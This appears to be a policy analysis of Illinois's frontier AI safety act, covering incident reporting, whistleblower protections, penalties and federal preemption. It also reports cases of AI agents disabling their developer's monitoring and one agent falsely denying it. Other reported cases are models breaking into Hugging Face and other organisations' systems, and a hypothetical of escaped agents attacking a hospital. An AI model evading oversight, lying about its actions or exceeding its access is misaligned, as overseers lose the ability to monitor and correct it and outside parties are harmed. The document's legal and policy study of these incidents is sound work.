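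OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, the day after it made the connection, so it could have met the 72-hour deadline counted from that point. The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because there was no sign of imminent danger to life. OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to a company spokesperson cited by KQED. Hugging Face also said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, and the FBI declined to comment on whether OpenAI had contacted it, according to The National (2026).

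### The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

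Because these cases involved no death, injury or catastrophic damage, they could qualify only as deception. They fit some parts of that definition better than the attack on Hugging Face does. The agents interfered directly with the developer's monitoring, apparently during routine work, so the exclusion for evaluations probably wouldn't apply.

The agent that made no false denial weakened the monitoring, but it probably falls outside the definition because acting openly on a misread instruction isn't deception. The other agent's denial is harder to classify. If it came after the damage and changed nothing, the agent didn't use deception to subvert the monitoring, but the state could argue that it did if the denial delayed staff from restoring the monitoring.

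The answer also depends on how dangerous the lapse was. Turning off one of several monitors for ten minutes on a harmless coding task would hardly increase catastrophic risk, but turning off the only monitor on an agent with access to model weights might. OpenAI's lack of an explanation doesn't excuse it from reporting, because the Act requires only a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the company must also reasonably believe that the lapse increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, and a company that doesn't understand its agent's behaviour can easily say it hasn't formed that belief.

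### Warnings before harm

California's emergency office defends the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. AI agents misbehave often, usually with trivial results. If developers had to report every agent that cheated on a test, officials could receive thousands of reports and miss a serious one. Companies might also investigate less if every odd result created a legal duty.

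These are good reasons to leave out minor misbehaviour, but the attack on Hugging Face was a serious warning that happened not to injure anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of "incident" that includes near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't), and notes that this is consistent with general safety research. Reports of near misses are especially valuable for catastrophic risks, because if developers have to report only after a disaster, the state may receive no reports for years and learn nothing that could help prevent one.

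The narrow definition also works against the law's purpose of producing evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats how to sort that information as one of the state's main choices.

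For now, the public depends largely on what companies choose to reveal. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems got into other organisations' live systems without permission. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which the company hadn't disclosed. SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents, Mission Local reported. A company that discloses no incidents may have better safeguards than the others or may be less open.

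New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, had broader wording that also covered incidents giving "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. That would probably have included the attack on Hugging Face without any argument over who had deceived whom. But developers would still have had to judge the risk themselves, and a company under pressure has a reason to judge it low.

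OpenAI's August proposal to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation is more concrete. It is limited to behaviour that could both get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That wording would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, because they interfered only with the company's own systems. The discovery of July 5, which was the last good chance to prevent the attack, might not be covered for the same reason.

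Illinois could add two events to its list of reportable incidents: a model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and a model taking control of or disabling its developer's security or monitoring. Whether either event happened is mostly a question of fact, so a developer wouldn't have to estimate catastrophic risk before deciding whether to report. The number of reports should be manageable. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, and an office could read several times that many short reports in a year.

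Developers can voluntarily report near misses that don't meet the current definition, but the public records exemption may discourage them. It covers reports "of a critical safety incident", so a journalist could argue that a near-miss report is a public record. The developer would then have to rely on more general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, to keep the details private.

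## How employees who report dangers are protected

Developers write their own incident reports and risk summaries, so the state may need employees to correct them. From January 1, 2027, Section 20 of the Act bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report serious dangers or violations. The Act also amends the older Illinois Whistleblower Act, which covers every industry. In Illinois, that law protects more people than Section 20 does and lets them sue.

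### The cases behind the rules

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

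More recent disputes have been about dismissals. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026. He claims that his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. In the lawsuit, he alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). That argument fits California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegality but not those who report only danger.

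In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, around the start of October 2026. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

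None of these accounts proves retaliation, but they show why the burden of proof matters, because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal.

### Whom Section 20 covers, and what they can report

Section 20 protects only covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". This plainly includes a biosecurity tester and excludes a salesperson, but it is less clear whether it includes a security engineer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found the same phrase ambiguous in California's law, where it could include anyone responsible for information security or only a few members of the safety team.

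The case for including security staff is slightly weaker in Illinois. The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes property loss, but the Illinois definition requires death or injury.

A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
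- The developer has violated the Act.

The employee needn't be right, but her belief must have a reasonable basis. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an employee who shared the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework would probably have met this standard, because OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

Violations are much easier to report than dangers. A late transparency report counts as a violation even if nobody is at risk, but a danger counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which is a high threshold. LawAI worried that employees can't easily calculate whether a risk meets that threshold and may stay silent as a result.

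The employee can report her information to the Agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She doesn't have to report to the company first. She can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, though the Act doesn't require the hotline's staff to know about AI.

Section 20 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, city councils or the company's independent auditor. Jacob Coxon, for example, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could become too powerful to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was then due to testify to the New York City Council. Section 20 lists neither the public nor the council as a recipient of protected disclosures.

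### Gagging contracts and notices of rights

A frontier developer of any size must not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or use a rule, policy or contract to prevent one. It also must not enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by the Whistleblower Act. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain lawful, so a company can still forbid staff from sharing its training methods with a rival.

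These rules would have solved only part of Kokotajlo's problem. An exit agreement that barred an employee from warning the attorney general would break the law, but one that barred her only from criticising the company in public might not.

Developers must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. The Act describes two ways to do this:

- The developer keeps a notice on display in every workplace, gives new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically sends one to those who work remotely.
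- The developer sends every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and makes sure that each of them receives and acknowledges it.

The yearly notice is more useful to employees because the company has to decide who is covered. If the company later disputes that a security engineer is covered, the notice she received is good evidence that she is.

Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) wrongly dates the whistleblower protections to January 1, 2028. They start a year earlier.

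### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report dangers or violations anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

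If an employee's report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person, though the act doesn't expressly forbid it. The company must still share the report with the other officers and directors.

To send monthly updates to an anonymous employee, a company needs something like a mailbox that the employee opens with a code. Even then, a report about a test that only three people ran will nearly identify its writer. The Act doesn't set a deadline for finishing an investigation, but quarterly reports to directors make it harder for them to claim later that nobody told them.

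An employee using the channel needs only to believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or violation, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI noticed a gap in the identical California rules. If an employee used the channel in good faith but without reasonable cause for her belief, and the company identified and punished her, the section that created the channel wouldn't protect her. In Illinois, the Whistleblower Act should largely close this gap.

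Two law firms have misdescribed the Act's reporting channel. Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026) describes it as a requirement for all frontier developers, but it applies only to large ones. Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as going further than California law, although California's SB 53 requires the same channel, updates and quarterly reports.

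### The older law that protects everyone else

The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects employees in any job if their employer has at least one employee in the state. An employee can report a violation of any law, or a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", to a government agency or a supervisor, and needs only a good faith belief that the violation or danger exists. Illinois courts hadn't yet defined "good faith" when the National Law Review discussed it, but it may require only honesty.

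Illinois's protections for employees who report dangers predate the AI law. *Public Act 103-0867* added protection for these reports from January 1, 2025, and replaced the "reasonable cause" standard with "good faith belief." An Illinois employee who believes in good faith that a model could help a poisoner kill 30 people is therefore protected if she warns the state, even if she isn't a covered employee and the danger falls below the AI law's threshold for catastrophic risk. Most states protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois is an exception, as is New York, the only one Sayidali and colleagues named.

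Illinois copied Section 20 from California, whose general law does not protect reports of danger. Illinois's general law already does, so much of the section matters less there. It mainly adds notices, an anonymous reporting channel and a ban on contracts that stop employees from reporting dangers.

The AI law also added a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that bars employers from punishing staff who honestly reveal, or threaten to reveal, "any violation" of the AI law. The sentence doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee who tells the auditor or a journalist could claim its protection. The company would reply that the legislature didn't mean to protect leaks to the press, since the Whistleblower Act's main provisions list government bodies and managers as the recipients.

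Because the new sentence isn't limited to violations by the employee's own employer, it could protect someone at an outside testing firm whose firm punishes her for reporting the developer. But the words "any violation" may require a real violation, not just an honest belief in one. An employee who might be wrong is safer reporting to a government agency, because the older provisions clearly protect mistaken reports made in good faith.

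If an employer retaliates, the employee can sue for whatever is necessary to "make the employee whole", including:

- a court order, or her old job back with the same seniority
- lost pay with interest, and compensation for future lost pay
- up to $10,000 in additional damages
- legal costs, including reasonable attorney's fees
- a further $10,000 penalty, which the employer pays to her

The fixed sums are trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. An employee's lost equity could be worth far more, and she could reasonably argue that full compensation must include it. The attorney general can also investigate using subpoenas and then sue on her behalf. Violating the Whistleblower Act is a misdemeanor.

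### Contractors, former staff and people outside Illinois

SB 315 doesn't define "employee", so Section 20 may not cover contractors. California's legislature deliberately removed contractors from SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Excluding contractors matters because developers often use them to test their models, as LawAI noted.

Many contractors count as employees under the Illinois Whistleblower Act. A company can exclude a contractor only if the person works free of its control, works outside its usual business or premises, and has an independent trade or business. A freelance tester who works at the developer's office under its manager's direction is an employee, regardless of her title in the contract. A consultant with her own office and other clients probably doesn't count as an employee.

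Protection is less certain for former employees. The Whistleblower Act prohibits a company from intentionally interfering with a former employee's new job, which should help someone who reported a danger before she left. It is less clear whether the law covers a person who first speaks out after leaving, because Section 20 and the Whistleblower Act both refer to disclosures by an "employee".

The largest practical limit on these protections may be where an employee works. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and an Illinois court would probably require a stronger connection to the state than having a colleague in Chicago. Their California staff will mainly have to rely on California law.

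### Comparison with California, New York and Congress

Section 20 has no remedies of its own. The Act's penalty section doesn't list whistleblower violations, and it states that the Act creates no private right to sue. Employees must therefore use the Whistleblower Act if a company retaliates. A company that fails to post a notice or set up the anonymous channel seems to face no specific penalty, unless it committed to these steps in its safety framework.

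*CA SB53* gives employees stronger protection. A covered employee only has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask for a quick court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

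Illinois has no rule like California's on the burden of proof. The Whistleblower Act gives an employer a defence if it acted "solely" for reasons unrelated to the disclosure, so an employer that fired someone partly for her warning can't use it. But the employee still has to show that the company retaliated because of what she disclosed, and she doesn't get California's lighter standard.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What danger they can report | Notable remedies |
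|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Section 20 | Covered employees | Danger from a catastrophic risk | None of its own |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees generally, including many contractors | Any substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs |
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees | Danger from a catastrophic risk | Lighter burden of proof, quick court orders and attorney's fees |
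| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | None | None |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former AI employees | Any substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement and double back pay |

New York employees still have their state's general whistleblower law, which LawAI says covers significant harm to even one person.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues praised these proposals for barring contracts that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration. Neither Illinois law has such a rule, so an employee who signed an arbitration clause might not be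 able to take her case to court.

### One evaluator's options

Suppose that in March 2028 an evaluator in a large developer's Chicago office learns that the company has just released a new model. The company's framework promises that outside experts will test a model's biological safeguards before release, but those experts haven't finished. The evaluator doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, but she doesn't need to, because breaking the framework violates the Act.

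| Route | Her protection | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Section 20 and the Whistleblower Act | The manager may have approved the release |
| A covered colleague with authority to investigate | Section 20, and the Whistleblower Act if the colleague counts as a supervisor | The company may do nothing |
| The anonymous channel | Section 20 and probably the Whistleblower Act | The details may reveal who she is |
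| The Agency | Section 20 and the Whistleblower Act | Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for the breach |
| The attorney general, directly or by hotline | Section 20 and the Whistleblower Act | Hotline staff may not understand the problem |
| A federal authority | Section 20 and the Whistleblower Act | No federal agency enforces the framework |
| Testimony in court or in a public body's investigation | The Whistleblower Act | Someone else must start the proceedings |
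| The company's auditor | Possibly the new sentence in the Whistleblower Act | No court has tested it |
| A journalist or the public | Possibly the new sentence in the Whistleblower Act | No court has tested it, and she may reveal trade secrets |

Her best option is probably a written report to the attorney general, who can seek a penalty for the broken promise and sue if the company retaliates. She can also use the anonymous channel, so that directors learn of the problem within a quarter. Her report to the state may not stay confidential, because the public-records exemption meant to cover employee reports cites the wrong section of the Act.

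Her manager might also ask her to write in the transparency report that the outside tests were complete. The Whistleblower Act protects her if she refuses because she believes in good faith that the statement would be illegal. If the company then fires her, it will probably give another reason, such as mishandling confidential files. Copying test records to a personal account would weaken her case, so it would be safer to tell the attorney general what the records contain and where the company keeps them.

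## How Illinois administers and enforces the Act

An employee's warning or an unfavorable audit leads to a penalty only if a state official acts on it. The Agency registers large developers, charges them fees and receives their reports, and the attorney general takes violators to court. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so neither office has enforced it yet. The nearest example of enforcement is in California, where the attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He relied mainly on laws that aren't specific to AI.

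### Who does what

| Task | Office |
|---|---|
| Register large developers, charge fees and publish the list | The Agency |
| Set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries | The Agency, after consulting the attorney general |
| Receive internal-use summaries | The Agency |
| Receive redacted audit reports | Both |
| Receive and review incident reports | Both |
| Report yearly to the governor and the General Assembly | The Agency, after consulting the attorney general |
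| Levy penalties for registration failures | The Agency, after notice and a hearing |
| Sue for the main penalties | The attorney general only |

The Agency (IEMA-OHS) says its main responsibility is preparing Illinois for disasters and terrorism. It runs a 24-hour communication centre, which would be useful if a developer had to report a dangerous incident outside office hours. Judging whether a company has broken a promise about biological testing takes different expertise, and the Act doesn't require either office to hire anyone who understands frontier models.

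The Act also gives the two offices few tools for finding violations. It doesn't let them demand a developer's internal records or inspect its premises. The attorney general would have to start with developers' publications, redacted audits, incident reports and employees' tips, then use investigative powers from other laws, such as the state's consumer fraud law. The Act also doesn't expressly give the Agency the power to write further rules, which New York's office has.

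### Registration and the public list

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls this requirement "state registration". It isn't a licence, since the Act gives the Agency no power to reject a developer for having unsafe models.

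The statement must give the developer's legal identity and every name it does business under, its main address, the address of each Illinois office, and three contacts. The first contact has to answer questions about the Act from the Agency and other government bodies.

Which owners a developer must list in its statement depends on whether its shares trade publicly. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years. Beneficial owners are those who have the benefit of the shares, even if the shares are registered in someone else's name. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, and most have no owner that large.

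A developer renews the statement every year. It must renew sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the information changes materially, for example when a new investor buys 8 percent of a private company.

The Agency must publish a list, without contact details, of the developers that have filed. The list will show which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. If a company with a well-known model is missing from it, reporters and competitors can ask why.

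The Agency could require more than the minimum, because the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency". It might ask each developer to name its frontier models and give their training compute, which outsiders now have to estimate. The public might be able to obtain some of this information, because the Act's list of records exempt from freedom of information requests doesn't include disclosure statements. But a developer could rely on general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets.

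### Fees

Each year the Agency estimates the cost of administering the Act and charges every large developer its "pro rata share", plus a share of any shortfall from earlier years. The fees are normally non-refundable.

The Act doesn't explain how to calculate a pro rata share. Suppose that administration costs $2 million a year and five developers register, one with $600 million in revenue and the other four with $600 billion combined. An equal split would cost each developer $400,000. If the Agency instead divided the cost in proportion to revenue, the developer with $600 million would pay about $2,000. It could afford either amount.

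Charging the developers spares taxpayers the expense and gives the Agency a way to pay for specialists. It also means a company's fee rises if others fail to register or pay. The Act doesn't make clear whether the fees can cover the attorney general's lawsuits as well as the Agency's own work. Money from the main penalties goes to a fund connected with the attorney general's office, not to the Agency.

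### Readiness in December 2026

With less than a month to go, the Agency doesn't appear to have published a disclosure form, a fee estimate or guidance for developers, or to have announced staff or a budget for the work. It may have prepared some of these without publicising them.

The missing registration form matters most, because registration becomes compulsory on the day the Act takes effect. Developers can't register until the form exists and the fee has been calculated. The Agency "may" penalize late filing but doesn't have to, so it could give developers a few extra weeks. It also needs a working channel for incident reports on January 1, because a developer could have to report an incident that week. The confidential channel for internal-use summaries is slightly less urgent, because developers normally submit those every three months.

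### The penalties and their scale

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document the Act requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits
- fails to have the yearly audit done
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own safety framework

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the amount must reflect how serious the violation was.

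The table compares a $1 million penalty with the revenue of four companies. The figures for Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, come from their 2025 results. OpenAI's figure is the yearly rate that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave for the end of 2025.

| Company | Yearly revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer at the threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | About 18 hours |
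| OpenAI | More than $20 billion | Less than 0.005% | Under half an hour |
| Meta | About $200 billion | 0.0005% | Under 3 minutes |
| Alphabet | About $400 billion | 0.00025% | About 80 seconds |

Similarly, Anthropic spends $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026.

The Act doesn't explain how to count multiple violations. If a developer misses four quarterly summaries, the attorney general could seek $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in total. The developer might reply that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after a court has penalised an earlier one, which would limit the total to $4 million. It might even argue that the four missed summaries are a single violation.

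The main penalty does not clearly increase the longer a violation lasts. The Act sets a daily penalty only for registration failures, so a court would probably treat a framework that is six months late as one violation rather than about 180.

### Gaps in the penalty sections

Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the Act, but the main penalty section covers only large ones. A smaller developer that hid a fatal loss of control over its model from the state would violate the Act but face no penalty under it. California's SB 53 has the same gap.

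Legislators may have wanted to spare startups from seven-figure penalties, but a lower maximum would have been better than no penalty, because filing a short incident report costs a startup almost nothing. For now, to penalize a startup that doesn't file one, the state would have to find another law that the startup had broken.

The registration penalty applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. The Act doesn't define that term, although it defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The obvious meaning is a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and a court would probably accept that, but a company could use the drafting mistake to prolong a hearing.

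After notice and a hearing, the Agency can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its statement or correct false information. A company might be willing to pay $365,000 for a full year of refusal to keep its owners' names out of the state's files. But the attorney general could argue that a missing statement is also a document the developer failed to send, which would allow the larger penalty.

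The daily charge doesn't apply to unpaid fees. For those, the Agency can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean the debt alone, in which case a developer loses nothing by paying late, or a penalty on top of the debt, in which case the developer pays double. The second reading, which favors the state, is better supported because the clause comes in a list of sanctions, but that list also mentions "fees, and costs", which weakens the argument.

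### Private lawsuits

Private parties can't sue a developer simply for violating the Act. A customer who finds that a company has published no framework can complain to the attorney general but can't sue. The main exception is for employees, who can sue under the Whistleblower Act if a company retaliates against them.

People can still sue over actual harm, because the Act preserves every right and remedy under existing law. For example, if a developer's agents escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence. The developer couldn't defend itself merely by showing that it had passed its audit.

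The documents the Act requires could help the hospital. If the framework promised an isolated test environment and the audit found that the developer hadn't built one, the hospital would have good evidence that the developer knew about the danger and ignored its own precautions. Illinois courts have long treated the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence. The developer would answer that the Act doesn't let private parties enforce it. No court has decided whether this kind of evidence is allowed.

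This gives developers another reason to promise less, because precise commitments are useful to plaintiffs' lawyers as well as to the public.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI for information on September 30. His office also said it was monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with state law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16, about four months after the attack, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

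The complaint's title page cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. None of the main news reports of the suit mentions a claim under SB 53.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case because state officials had already decided that it didn't require anyone to report the attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

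The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

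A penalty of $2,500 per violation can add up to a large total, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring the figure to $2.5 billion each. Illinois penalties could not easily reach that level. If OpenAI had broken its framework once and made two misleading statements, Illinois could collect at most $7 million under its Act.

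The limited damage at Hugging Face weakens Bonta's claim about the public's shared rights. The intruders got into five customer datasets, Xinhua reported, and the platform found no other effect on its customer-facing models or datasets. To compensate, Bonta argues in the complaint that almost anything connected to a computer network could be at risk next time, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments. The claim that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring seems easier to prove, because the court can compare what the company promised with what it did.

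OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals, and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

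The first point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems. But it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The court has not ruled on any of this.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The California Attorney General alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. The dispute shows that an attorney general may learn little even with a subpoena, and the Illinois Act doesn't grant subpoena power.

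Illinois could bring a similar case under its own consumer fraud law, which the Act leaves intact. After January 2027, the attorney general could also use a false statement in a transparency report to support claims under both the Act and the consumer fraud law.

### Whether the fines are too small

On the figures alone, the penalties look too small to deter a leading company. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $50 million a week, and its framework requires another week of outside tests before release. If it skips the tests, it gains $50 million and risks a first penalty of at most $1 million, so it would come out ahead even if the state were certain to catch it. The penalty would matter more to a company close to the revenue threshold, with total income of about $10 million a week, but might still be too small to deter it.

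Supporters of the Act can reply that companies fear the lawsuit more than the fine. A suit takes up executives' time, makes national news and may force the company to hand over internal emails. OpenAI's behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face gives this view some support. By the end of August, well before Bonta sued, OpenAI had promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, and it had asked California for a stricter law. It would have had good reasons to improve its security anyway, so publicity doesn't fully explain its response.

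Publicity has had less obvious effect on OpenAI's paperwork. The Midas Project accused the company in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex. In September it accused OpenAI again, this time of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments the company had promised, including for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Neither allegation has been tested in court. If the second is right, the bad press in February didn't get OpenAI to publish all the assessments it had promised.

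Investors are another possible source of pressure. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence and deceptive trade practices, and named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The suit added legal risk weeks before OpenAI was expected to file for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. A company selling shares has to tell buyers about major lawsuits, and a signed audit report that lists broken promises would be hard to explain. But OpenAI was already facing suits from at least eight states over ChatGPT's effects on users, Boone reported. One more case over a late document, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, might not worry investors much.

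Bad publicity and pressure from investors also deter only violations that outsiders can see. A large developer's failure to publish an audit report is easy to spot, but people outside the company may not notice if it leaves a serious danger out of a confidential summary or decides that an incident doesn't qualify for a report. These hidden violations matter most for safety, and deterring them depends on auditors and employees finding them and on an attorney general willing to sue.

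The legislature could strengthen the threat of penalties by tying the maximum to revenue, as European regulators do. At 1 percent of revenue, the maximum would be $5 million for a company at the revenue threshold and about $4 billion for Alphabet. The legislature could also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to follow its framework, which would matter far more to a company of Alphabet's size than a fine equal to 80 seconds of its revenue.

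## How the Act fits with federal law and other states' laws

Illinois wrote the Act to give way to an equivalent federal standard, but none exists yet. A court could strike the Act down or Congress could override it, and the Trump administration has encouraged both approaches to state AI laws. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit had been reported against the Act or its counterparts in California and New York, and Congress hadn't passed a law on frontier models.

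### Complying through a federal standard

Under Section 17, the Agency must list on its website at least one federal law, regulation or guidance document that a developer can follow instead of the Act. A document qualifies only if it meets these conditions:

- Its rules for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the Act's, or stricter. The reports needn't go to Illinois.
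- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act.
- It requires large developers to undergo independent audits of their catastrophic risk assessments and their incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to the Act's, or stricter.

The audit condition is oddly worded, because a federal law that copied the Illinois audit word for word might not count as equivalent. The Act's own audit covers Section 10, which doesn't contain the duty to report incidents.

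The Agency has a duty to designate qualifying federal rules or guidance, but none currently appears to exist. The June 2026 executive order that Latham & Watkins cited sets up a government review of new frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily, and reviewing a model isn't the same as auditing a company. The Securities and Exchange Commission makes listed companies disclose serious cyberattacks within days, but it doesn't require audits of their work on catastrophic risk.

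Voluntary federal guidance might one day qualify under Section 17. If the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation published guidance on incident reports and audits, a developer that wanted to use it would declare its intention to the Agency. Any failure to meet the guidance would then violate Illinois law until the developer withdrew its declaration. An opponent could object that voluntary guidance doesn't "require" an audit, as Section 17 demands.

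It is also unclear how much of the Act a developer could avoid by meeting the federal standard. A developer counts as complying with "this Act" to the extent that it meets that standard. It might claim that this frees it from registering with the Agency or running an anonymous channel for employees, but a court would more likely limit the exemption to duties that the federal standard covers.

Breaking the federal standard violates the Act, but the penalty section doesn't list that violation. To seek a penalty, the attorney general would have to show that the same conduct was also a listed violation, such as failing to report an incident.

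California's version of this option covers only incident reporting. So even if a federal standard replaced most of the Act in Illinois, a developer covered by both states' laws would still need a safety framework and transparency reports in California.

### The administration's campaign against state laws

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) highlights Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued in December 2025. Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Under the order, states with such laws could also lose broadband grants and other federal money. The White House said it wouldn't target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. The Act's ban on false statements might fit that exception, but its audit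 requirement probably doesn't.

Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department was due to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force by March 11, 2026. The list could have included California's and New York's laws, but not the Act, which Illinois hadn't yet passed. In a policy framework released the same month, the administration urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's approach.

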